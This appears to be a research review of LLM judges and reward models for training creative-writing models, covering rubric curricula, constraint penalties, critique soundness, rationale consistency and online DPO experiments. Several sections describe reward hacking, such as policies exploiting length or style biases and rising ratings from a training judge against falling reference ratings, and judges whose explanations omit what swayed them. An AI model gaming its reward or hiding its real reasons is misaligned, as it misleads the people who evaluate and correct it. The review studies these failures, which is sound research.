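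StoryReward also appears to favor stories with uneven sentence lengths. The stories it chose scored 11.8% higher than the correct stories on a measure of how often a story mixes very short sentences with very long ones, and its wrong choices scored higher than its right ones. A policy trained on its scores might learn to use one-word sentences throughout its stories.

No one has tested this, because Xia and colleagues used the judge only to select stories. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and human annotators ranked them. When StoryReward and another reward model each picked a story, the annotators had ranked StoryReward's pick lower in fewer than 30% of cases. These rankings are useful evidence, but the writing model can't adapt to the judge when the judge only selects from 16 finished drafts.

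### Changing the criteria during training

A policy has that opportunity at every update, and a judge with fixed criteria gives it a fixed target. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gradually introduces new criteria during training, with a judge that compares the policy's answers in pairs. The method uses no new human labels and no stronger model as a teacher. It relies on the idea that a model can often recognise the better of two stories even when it couldn't have written it.

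The bear story illustrates how this might make hacking harder. Suppose the judge first rewards vivid detail. The policy learns to fill each paragraph with the smell of seaweed and the texture of wet fur, and after a few hundred updates every story in the group does so. The criterion then no longer separates good stories from weak ones, and the easiest way to win is to add more of the same detail.

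Now the judge also evaluates pacing. Stories that stop to describe seaweed for three paragraphs lose to stories in which the bear reaches the seal. The old trick now makes a story more likely to lose, and differences that had no effect before begin to affect the outcome. This would fit the reported results, in which the output of Motwani and colleagues' policy stayed varied and continued to improve beyond 1,000 training steps, while the baselines stalled or collapsed within a few hundred.

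Research on other subjects supports the concern about long training against the same criteria. Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI, studied judges that follow rubrics in medicine and science. Policies trained with weak judges exploited them more as training went on, and the failures followed recurring patterns. For example, a judge might accept an answer that met only some of a criterion's requirements.

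A judge with that habit would probably misread new criteria in the same way. Length bias could also survive any change of criteria, because a judge can find reasons to call a longer story more vivid, better paced and deeper. Changing the criteria should therefore work best against tricks that exploit a single criterion. If the old criteria are kept when new ones are added, even those tricks still have some effect, though it shrinks as the number of criteria grows.

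The abstract of *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that the trained model's creative writing was preferred to the base model's 70.5% of the time. It doesn't name the judge for that figure, but it reports consistent gains across several creative-writing benchmarks and judges. The paper's summary for general readers attributes a 70% preference to human readers.

Beating the base model is a modest test. The writer in *Rewarding Creativity* won 72.4% of comparisons with its own starting point, using a judge that kept the same kind of criteria. The longer period of improvement is more distinctive. But the method combines pairwise comparison with changing criteria, and the overall result doesn't show how much each contributed, how often the judge would agree with readers on fixed pairs, or how a scalar judge would have done.

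### A scalar judge with a separate check

In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Tencent added a second model to help with the weaknesses of a scalar writing judge. They trained the scalar judge with the Bradley-Terry loss on 200,000 human preferences. The second model, an unmodified 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, checks whether an answer obeys the request. It turns the request into a list of constraints, such as a word limit or a required phrase, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them.

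A fixed penalty for failing might be too small to matter in one group and needlessly large in another. Liao and colleagues calculate a new penalty $\delta$ for every group, large enough to give every failing answer a negative advantage:

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $k$ is the number that fail, $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the failing answers, and $\gamma$ is how far below the new average that answer must end up. In the paper's example, the scores of three answers total 19, and the one failing answer has a score of 8. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The failing answer drops to 4, one point below the new average of 5.

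The rule can also reward dull writing. Suppose four advertising slogans score 9, 8.5, 3 and 2, and the two best exceed the word limit. The penalty of 8.75 lowers their scores to 0.25 and −0.25, which brings the average of all four down to 1.25. Both weak slogans now have positive advantages, so the policy learns to write more like them. This may be acceptable for a slogan that has to fit on a label, but the rule would penalize a story in the same way for running ten words over its limit.

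Liao and colleagues trained several models on 8,739 writing requests. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 32B. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the WritingBench answers out of 10. WriteEval is the team's own test, in which Claude Opus 4 compares each answer with one that human experts picked as the best of six. The last column gives accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

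| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval wins | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 83.4% |
| Scalar judge only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 9.3% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 86.7% |

Training with the scalar judge alone improved the model's writing scores but made it worse at following instructions. The model's answers also grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which Liao and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. Adding the constraint check limited answer length and raised both the writing and instruction-following scores.

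The changing penalty explains only part of the improvement. The full method also drops groups in which every answer scores very high, every answer scores very low, or every answer fails the check. On WritingBench, this filter added 0.59 points, while the penalty without the filter scored 0.21 points higher than averaging the two rewards.

Human evaluators compared the models' answers to 200 WriteEval requests. They preferred RLMR to the model trained on the scalar judge alone in 45.5% of cases, and to the model trained on the average of the two rewards in 33.5%. Ties were possible, so a method can lead with fewer than half the wins. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, but the paper doesn't explain where it comes from. It can't come from a single comparison on these requests, since 72.75% of 200 is 145.5.

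In one example, a doctor wants to reply to a patient's letter of thanks and gives the exact sentences that must begin and end the body. The model trained on the scalar judge alone writes warmly but leaves out the required opening. With the check, RLMR's letter includes the opening, but the check doesn't stop the model from printing labels such as "Salutation" and "Greeting" above the parts of the letter, which the doctor would have to delete before sending it.

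## Testing whether the critique itself is sound

A judge can pick the better answer and give bad reasons for its choice. Suppose a user asks for a short poem about a lighthouse, and the judge compares two responses. The first has no rhymes and ends with the widowed keeper setting out two cups from habit. The second rhymes neatly and compares the light to hope. Readers prefer the first, and so does the judge, but its critique praises the poem's "steady rhyme scheme".

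The usual training reward depends only on the verdict, as DeepSeek-GRM's did. If a critique invents a rhyme scheme but picks the right poem, and other critiques in its group pick the wrong one, GRPO makes both the invented rhyme scheme and the correct choice more probable.

How much the critique's soundness matters depends on how it is used. Developers hope that writing a critique makes the judge's verdict more accurate, but they may also read it to learn why the judge chose as it did, or pass it to the writing model as advice. A critique that describes a nonexistent rhyme scheme could still improve the verdict, because writing it made the judge go through both poems line by line. It might not explain the verdict, since the judge may have chosen the first poem because it was longer. And the writing model couldn't follow advice to keep a rhyme scheme that the poem doesn't have.

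### How often a right verdict comes with wrong reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, a set of general preference pairs with written explanations. A flawed critique accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. In maths, where a guess is seldom right, correct answers rarely came from faulty solutions.

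Gemini 2.5 Pro identified flawed critiques by comparing them with the human ones. On 49 critiques that the researchers labelled, it was right 92% of the time when it compared only the main points. Without a human critique for comparison, it was right 73% of the time, so asking a second model whether a critique looks sound is a much weaker check.

In one of the paper's examples, the judge compares messages comforting a friend who has lost a job. It finds "I'm so sorry to hear" too sombre and picks a more upbeat message, while the human critique says that message dismisses the friend's feelings. Wang, Wang and colleagues present this as a correct verdict reached for trivial reasons, but the human critique suggests that the verdict was wrong too.

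### Matching a judge's reasons to human reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, developed a finer measure, which they call *rationale consistency*. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on a pair into separate, specific reasons and drops the vague ones.
2. The judge lists its five most important reasons, then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model scores how well the judge's list covers each human reason, from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a broad remark can't match them all.

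For $N$ pairs, the measure is

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of human reasons for pair $k$ and $S_k$ is the total of their match scores. In one example, people gave three reasons for preferring one of two stories about characters from *Naruto*, a Japanese comic. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with their choice, but mostly because the story had a "better plot" and was "more descriptive". It partly matched one human reason, for a score of 0.25, and missed the other two, so its consistency was 0.25/3, or 8.3%. DeepSeek-R1 picked the same story and matched all three reasons.

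The researchers tested 19 models on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs covering general conversation, code, science and several languages. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. In one pair, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models picked the answer that people preferred. o3 pointed out that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name, and matched three of the four human reasons. o3-mini matched none of them and credited the winning answer for its heading, which said the advertisements were under 100 characters.

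The heading was accurate in this case, but a policy trained on o3-mini's verdicts could learn to add such a heading whether or not its text met the limit, and so earn reward through over-explanation.

The best models had a consistency of only about 40%. Wang, Liu and colleagues also built a test of 207 creative-writing pairs, including fiction, essays, film reviews and popular science. The models ranked in much the same order on this test, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first place.

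A judge can have good reasons and still score low. One reader may love the lighthouse poem for the two cups and another for its plain language, and each would score poorly against the other's list. The researchers don't report how well one annotator's reasons match another's, so it's unclear how far 40% is from human performance. The measure also favours points that a reader can locate in the text. A language model used to prepare the writing test discarded the comment "the writing flows naturally" as too vague, yet flow can be a good reason to prefer a poem.

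### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

To use the measure in training, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied a reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\,m_k$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $n$ is the number of human reasons. $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match.

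Suppose readers gave three reasons for preferring the lighthouse poem, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. If the verdict is correct, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56. If the matches come third and fourth instead, it is (1/3 + 2/4)/3, or 0.28. The reward is therefore higher when the judge lists the important reasons first. If none of its reasons match, the reward is zero, even if the judge picks the right poem.

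However, the formula barely penalizes invented reasons. If the judge adds the imaginary rhyme scheme after its last matching reason, the reward stays the same.

The reward needs to cover both the reasons and the verdict. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own critique. *EnGRICH* likewise gives credit for a critique only if the verdict is correct.

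The researchers trained Qwen3 judges of two sizes with GRPO, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with the combined reward. They measured static accuracy on RM-Bench, which covers chat, maths, code and safety, and on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

| Judge and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict alone | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| 14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
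| 30B, verdict alone | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| 30B, verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Rewarding the reasons raised accuracy on both tests, but neither is a test of creative writing. All four judges wrote reasons before their verdicts, so the results show that better supervision of the reasons can improve verdicts, but not that writing reasons is better than writing none. LitBench made that comparison on stories, and the judge that wrote a critique first did worse.

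Rewarding the verdict alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, based on labels from DeepSeek-R1. With the combined reward, that share fell below 0.1%. Wang, Liu and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term usually applied to a model that hides its goals during training. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the judge was hiding anything. The reasons could have become worse simply because the reward didn't depend on them.

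*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline on general data. Training on the verdict alone raised the judge's overall accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its accuracy in comparing answers on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The paper's remedy includes a second model that compares the answers on one criterion at a time without seeing the judge's verdict. Asked only which lighthouse poem rhymes better, this model should pick the second poem, and the judge would lose credit for its claim. With this check and guidance from reference criteria, accuracy on individual criteria rose to 65.8% and overall accuracy to 76.7%.

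### What changed for creative writing

Wang, Liu and colleagues then used the two 30-billion-parameter judges to train a policy of the same size. The policy scores below come from Arena-Hard-V2. "Before training" refers to the judge in the first two rows and to the policy in the last two.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict alone | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with human reasons, general | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
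| Judge's agreement with human reasons, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Policy's score, hard prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Policy's score, creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |

The combined reward added 7 points to the policy's creative-writing score, well beyond the reported margins of about 2 points, but on the hard prompts the margins overlap. Training with either judge produced about 21 of the 28 points of improvement.

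The judge's agreement with people on creative writing barely rose above its starting level. The combined reward mainly prevented the decline caused by rewarding verdicts alone. The better policy therefore didn't need a judge that had learned to explain literary taste. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest instead that careful judges are harder to fool about the implicit constraints in creative-writing requests, in which they include required elements and strict word limits. This explanation fits the advertising example, but they didn't test it separately. They also report no human evaluation of the policy's writing and no figures for its length.

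Wang, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a 7-billion-parameter judge for matching human critiques hardly changed its accuracy on stories. It scored 65.8% on LitBench with that reward and 65.4% without it, and 55.2% and 53.3% on WritingPreferenceBench. Differences this small could be due to chance. The policy they trained with the judge still beat its counterpart on Arena-Hard-V2, by 52% to 39% on average across four language-model evaluators, and its answers were shorter. The paper doesn't report results for the creative-writing prompts separately.

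Human critiques are expensive to collect, and both teams relied on HelpSteer3 for them. For pairs without human critiques, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, and they kept updating that model as the judge changed.

### Whether the critique gives the judge's real reasons

A critique can match the reasons people give without stating what decided the verdict. The lighthouse judge could learn to mention the two cups because people do, and still choose the longer poem every time. A better test is to change a feature the judge should ignore, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the critique mentions that feature.

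Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, using 100 story pairs from LitBench. They labelled one story in each pair as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the stories. The swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71, in favour of the supposedly newer story. Neither model mentioned the date in any of its explanations. Of the other four judges, two never mentioned it and two mentioned it in 1% and 5% of explanations.

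On factual questions, two of the six models mentioned the date about half the time, but their verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points, so mentioning the date evidently didn't remove its influence. Perhaps a date seems a more legitimate reason to prefer a factual answer than to prefer a story.

The experiment is strong evidence that these explanations left out something that affected the verdict. But the judges were older models without special training, they wrote only brief explanations, and the required format made them choose before explaining. A critique-first judge writes its reasons before it chooses, so those reasons can influence the verdict, but they may still be incomplete. Repeating the test on such a judge, with padding instead of dates, would show whether length affects its verdicts without being mentioned in its critiques.

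Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, propose checking whether the critique is valid and whether it supports the verdict. The check needs no human explanations, and they report that it improves both the judging and the critiques. It should catch the imaginary rhyme scheme, but it could still pass a critique that makes a good case for the first poem without mentioning the judge's preference for length.

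### Judging a critique by the revision

A writer needs advice it can act on, regardless of how the judge reached its verdict. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give such advice. The model critiques a single draft rather than choosing between two answers, so it is not a pairwise judge.

The writer revises its draft using the critique. A judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, then reads the request, the draft, the critique and the revision, and answers four questions with scores from 1 to 10:

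- Does the critique identify a real and important weakness?
- Did the writer follow it?
- Did the revision improve the aspect that the critique targeted?
- Did the critique and the revision stay faithful to the request?

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore, which is the critic's reward. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, the same writer revises the draft once per critique, and GRPO updates the critic using the four scores. Advice to keep the imaginary rhyme scheme should score poorly even if the revision happens to be better.

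To test the critiques directly, Kim and colleagues had Qwen3-8B revise the same drafts with different kinds of advice. The drafts averaged 72.3 out of 100 on WritingBench.

| Advice given to the writer | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None, just a request to improve the draft | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's advice for a different draft | +0.55 |
| gpt-oss-120B's critique | +1.49 |
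| Trained 8B critic's critique | +2.78 |

This is good evidence that specific advice helps, because a second attempt without it gained only about a third as much. Advice meant for another draft was worse than none. The much larger gpt-oss-120B improved on the bare request by only half a point.

The researchers then trained the writer on the revisions that gpt-oss-120B preferred to the original drafts. They used *direct preference optimization*, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. The trained writer receives no critique when it answers a new request. The table gives results on WritingBench, on the creative long-form part of HelloBench, and on DeepResearch-Gym, which scores a research report by the percentage of expected points it covers.

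| Source of the critiques | WritingBench | HelloBench | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original writer) | 72.3 | 39.1 | 71.9 |
| Frozen gpt-oss-120B | 75.4 | 50.9 | 73.5 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for critique quality alone | 75.2 | 49.8 | 74.2 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for better revisions alone | 75.6 | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| 8B critic, TAIScore | 76.0 | 53.8 | 75.2 |
| 8B critic, TAIScore, trained in turns with the writer | 76.7 | 54.6 | 76.1 |

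The writing model trained with the 8-billion-parameter critic outscores the one trained with the frozen 120-billion-parameter critic in every comparison, though by only 0.6 points on WritingBench, whose automatic scores have been unreliable before. Three human annotators compared the two writing models on 50 WritingBench requests. By majority vote, they preferred the one trained with the small critic on 35 requests and the other on 7. This result is clearer than the automatic scores, although WritingBench includes much business and academic writing.

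The small critic's success depended partly on the large model, gpt-oss-120B, which also supplied its rewards. As a check, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the revisions, and it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 78% of the comparisons that neither model scored as a tie.

A critique can also be too ambitious for the writer to follow. For a birthday love poem, an 8-billion-parameter critic's critique called for tightening wordy lines and replacing generic metaphors of river and sky, and the writer made those changes. A 32-billion-parameter critic's critique called for new line lengths, a progression through the seasons and a quiet ending, all in 12 to 14 lines. This critique scored higher for quality, but the same writer produced 17 lines, kept several clichés and ended with another cosmic declaration. Kim and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem. On average,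 the larger critic's advice still led to slightly better revisions by this writer, even though the writer followed it less closely.

The evidence that critiques help a writer is weaker for pairwise judges. Wang, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro use their judges' critiques to revise answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, which originally scored 3.4% on Arena-Hard-V2. The revised answers scored 7.0% with critiques from the judge trained on human reasons and 6.6% with critiques from the judge trained on verdicts alone. Gemini is a far stronger writer than the 7-billion-parameter model, so some of the improvement probably came from Gemini itself.

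## Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models: when more accurate judges trained weaker writers

Training a writer on a judge's verdicts can take days, so developers usually pick a judge by its accuracy on fixed pairs. Raychev and colleagues tested whether that works for stories. They trained verdict-only and critique-first judges of five sizes, then trained writers on the verdicts of both kinds. The critique-first judges were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained the higher-rated writer in seven of eight comparisons. Writing-Zero also found that the less accurate judge trained the better-rated writer, but it compared only one pair of judges and used two different training algorithms. The new comparison is much broader, though its ratings come from another language model, and a second model's ratings differed little between the writers.

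### One reference judge and ten smaller ones

Human readers are too slow and expensive to rate thousands of stories from dozens of training runs, so the researchers used a *reference judge* instead, a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters that outputs only a verdict. They fine-tuned it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench, presenting each pair in both orders and using the Reddit votes as labels. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time.

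The reference judge then labelled about 21,800 more pairs of human-written stories. The researchers used these labels, but not the votes, to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained a verdict-only judge by supervised fine-tuning and a critique-first judge by GRPO. They prompted these judges only to choose the reply that better fulfils the instruction. The prompt doesn't list or request criteria, so the critique-first judges reason freely, whereas Writing-Zero's judge has to write weighted criteria first.

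The writers were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on prompts from r/WritingPrompts. Their instructions ruled out titles, notes and commentary, so we can learn little about over-explanation from the experiment. Every ten training steps, the researchers saved a set of stories from each writer for rating.

This design compares all the judges on how well they predict one fixed set of preferences, and the reference judge can give as many verdicts as the researchers need. The drawback is that "better" means better according to the reference judge.

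### Online direct preference optimization

The writers learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only the name of the winner in each pair. There is no need for BRPO's random reference or RRC's win counts, because no step converts verdicts into numerical rewards. For a prompt $x$ with a winning story $y^+$ and a losing story $y^-$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

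Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes story $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference model. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) explains that this is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The reference model writes stories and is separate from the reference judge. The margin $\Delta$ measures how much training has favoured the winner over the loser. The formula is again the Bradley-Terry loss, with a log ratio of probabilities in place of a scalar judge's score.

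At the start, the policy and the frozen model are identical, so $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose both stories have 500 tokens, and training makes each of the winner's tokens 5% more probable and each of the loser's 5% less probable. Then $\Delta$ is about 50. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value in most of the experiments, $\beta\Delta$ is 1 and the loss is 0.31. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which scales the update towards the winner, has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27. With $\beta = 0.1$ it would be below 0.01, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started.

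In ordinary DPO, the pairs come from a fixed dataset. Lambert says the method is popular because it takes few resources, since developers need neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning algorithm. In *online* DPO, the policy writes two new stories for each prompt at every step, and a judge picks the winner. Running the judge takes extra compute, but its verdicts are about stories the policy is currently writing. Online DPO also brings back the risk of reward hacking.

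The judge reads each pair in both orders. If it picks a different story each time, the two verdicts cancel out and the pair is dropped. An unreadable verdict counts as zero, so a single valid verdict can decide the pair.

### Reinforcement learning against distillation

Training and the choice of training method both made a large difference to the accuracy of the critique-first judges. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge's labels.

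| Training of the critique-first judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| STaR (fine-tuning on its own successful reasoning) | 60.7% |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B's reasoning | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

The 83.2% isn't comparable with the 78% that LitBench's best judges reached, because those judges had to predict Reddit votes, which are noisy and probably harder to predict than a model's preferences. Sampling 5 or 16 critiques and taking a majority vote helped only modestly, so the researchers used one critique per order when training the writers.

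GRPO's lead over distillation may depend on the teacher. The distilled reasoning apparently came from the ordinary Qwen3-32B model, which had not learned the reference judge's preferences. The reference judge could not supply this reasoning because it writes none.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides other evidence for GRPO. It trained Llama judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs. About 17,000 of the pairs used ordinary user requests, and a model produced the worse answer by altering the request and answering the altered version. The other 5,000 pairs used maths problems, with one wrong solution in each pair.

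With 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 85.7% on RewardBench. A Llama model of the same size, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's general reasoning, scored 73.7%, and a judge trained with ordinary DPO on the same data as J1 scored 83.0%. On PPE Preference, which records people's choices, J1's lead over the Llama model shrank to less than a point (60.3% against 59.4%). So the large advantage J1 gained from GRPO didn't extend to predicting human preferences, at least in that comparison.

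### Verdict-only judges trained the higher-rated writers

Raychev and colleagues rated the writers on the Elo scale, best known from chess, where only the differences between ratings matter. A 400-point lead means the odds are 10 to 1 that the reference judge will prefer the higher-rated writer's story, and a 126-point lead means it should prefer that story about 67% of the time.

The table compares each writer trained on a verdict-only judge with the matching writer trained on a critique-first judge. A positive gap means the writer trained on the verdict-only judge did better, and the last column converts the gap into an expected share of wins.

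| Writer | Judge | Gap in peak rating | 95% interval | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

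The mean gap is 126 points, and five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The smallest writer is the only exception. Averaging each writer's five best snapshots, to reduce the effect of a single lucky one, gives the same seven wins and a mean gap of 107 points.

The intervals are too narrow because the researchers calculated them by resampling the recorded comparisons from only one training run per setting, which leaves out the variation between runs. If the two kinds of judge were equally good, a split of at least 7 to 1 in either direction would still occur about 7% of the time. Four of the eight settings also use 4-billion-parameter judges, so a quirk of one judge could affect half the results.

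### Rising on one scale and falling on the other

The researchers also rated the writers with the judges that had trained them. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter writer and a critique-first judge of the same size, the writer's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460. Over the same period, its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales have different zero points, so only the directions of change can be compared. A fall of 302 points on the reference judge's scale means the earlier writer should beat the later one about 85% of the time.

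This is the usual pattern in reward hacking, though the reference judge could also have misjudged the later stories. Writers trained on verdict-only judges declined less, losing an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training across the eight settings, compared with 130 for writers trained on critique-first judges.

At step 450, the trained judge's writer was ahead of the untrained critique-first judge's writer, with a rating of 577 against 414. Ten steps later, the untrained judge's writer was ahead by 542 to 501. It had gained 128 points, as much as the average gap between the two kinds of judge, so any conclusion from a single snapshot is fragile.

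In a separate test with a verdict-only judge, using a larger $\beta$ to keep the policy close to the frozen model lowered the writer's peak rating from the reference judge. The peak was about 378 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 1122 with $\beta = 0.002$, the smallest value tested. The largest $\beta$ mostly prevented improvement, at least within the length of these runs.

### The judge that trained for longer

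More training can make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a writer. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter critique-first judge at seven points in its training and used each version to train a writer.

| GRPO steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The judge from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better writer than the judge from step 300, with 82.3%. This comparison is cleaner in one way than the main one because both judges have the same format, size and training method. But it again relies on one run per judge, and the judges' accuracies are only about 3 points apart.

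Raychev and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that GRPO may teach a judge reasoning that produces the right labels for the training stories but fails on stories the policy writes. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that rewarding verdicts alone made a judge's reasons worse. This makes the suggestion more plausible, since the critique-first judges here also learned from verdicts alone.

### Why equal error rates can give different updates

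The DPO loss shows how two judges with the same accuracy can push a writer in different directions. Take a pair in which the reference judge prefers $y^+$. If the smaller judge agrees, the loss is $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. If it picks the other story, the sign of the margin flips, and the loss is $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Their gradients, which determine the update, are

$$\nabla\ell_+ = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta, \qquad \nabla\ell_- = \beta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta$$

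Since $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ and $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ add up to 1, the difference is

$$\nabla\ell_- - \nabla\ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

Each mistake therefore changes the update by $\beta\nabla\Delta$. The size and direction of this term depend on the pair, but accuracy reflects only how many mistakes the judge makes.

The harm from a wrong verdict depends partly on the size of $\nabla\Delta$. If two bear stories differ only in the name of the seal, changes to the writer that make one more probable also make the other more probable, so they almost cancel in $\nabla\Delta$ and a wrong verdict does little harm. If one story is a quiet scene and the other a chase, the same mistake has a larger effect. The direction of $\nabla\Delta$ also matters because mistakes that all favour chases add up, like those of the hypothetical judge that favoured stories with a moral.

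Because of the filter, two judges can differ in which pairs reach the update as well as in the labels they give. The filter drops close pairs on which a judge contradicts itself, so that judge trains the writer mostly on clear cases. If a judge is consistently wrong about close pairs, the filter keeps them and the writer trains on the judge's mistakes. Raychev and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because they didn't keep the data needed to measure the effect of individual mistakes.

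*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another property that accuracy doesn't measure, which is how far apart a judge's scores are. Suppose the true order of four stories, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. One judge scores them 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47, which is the right order. Another scores them 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which reverses B and C. The second judge orders only five of the six pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is 170 times as large.

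Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to $\text{variance}^{-1/3}$, so it grows as the variance shrinks. In this example it is about 5.5 times higher for the more accurate judge. They also prove that a perfectly accurate judge can improve a policy arbitrarily more slowly than a very inaccurate one. The variance also depends on the policy, because a judge may give clearly different scores to one model's stories and nearly equal scores to another's. The best judge for one writer may therefore be a poor one for another.

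The proofs concern updates based on the size of the reward. Online DPO uses only which response won, so the proofs can't directly explain why the verdict-only judges did better. They do show that the gap between accuracy and usefulness isn't limited to stories or to generative judges.

Earlier experiments with other reward models had also found that more accurate ones don't always train better policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trained, and reward models of similar accuracy trained policies of quite different quality. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), which covered the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers, moderately accurate reward models trained the best language models.

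### A bonus that cancels out

The critique-first judges were supposed to get an extra reward for ignoring the order of the stories. Each correct critique earned 1 point, plus a second point if most critiques of that pair of stories were right in both orders.

GRPO cancels the effect of this bonus. Suppose the judge writes eight critiques of a pair in one order, and six are right. Without the bonus, the rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. With the bonus, they are six 2s and two 0s, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. In both cases, each correct critique gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73.

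The bonus doubles every reward in the group, and dividing by the standard deviation undoes the doubling, so rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.5 and ±1, respectively, and the judges would have learned more from pairs on which they were consistent. *GDPO* (2026) describes the same problem in training with several rewards more generally. Raychev and colleagues found the cancellation themselves and don't credit the bonus for any of the judges' accuracy.

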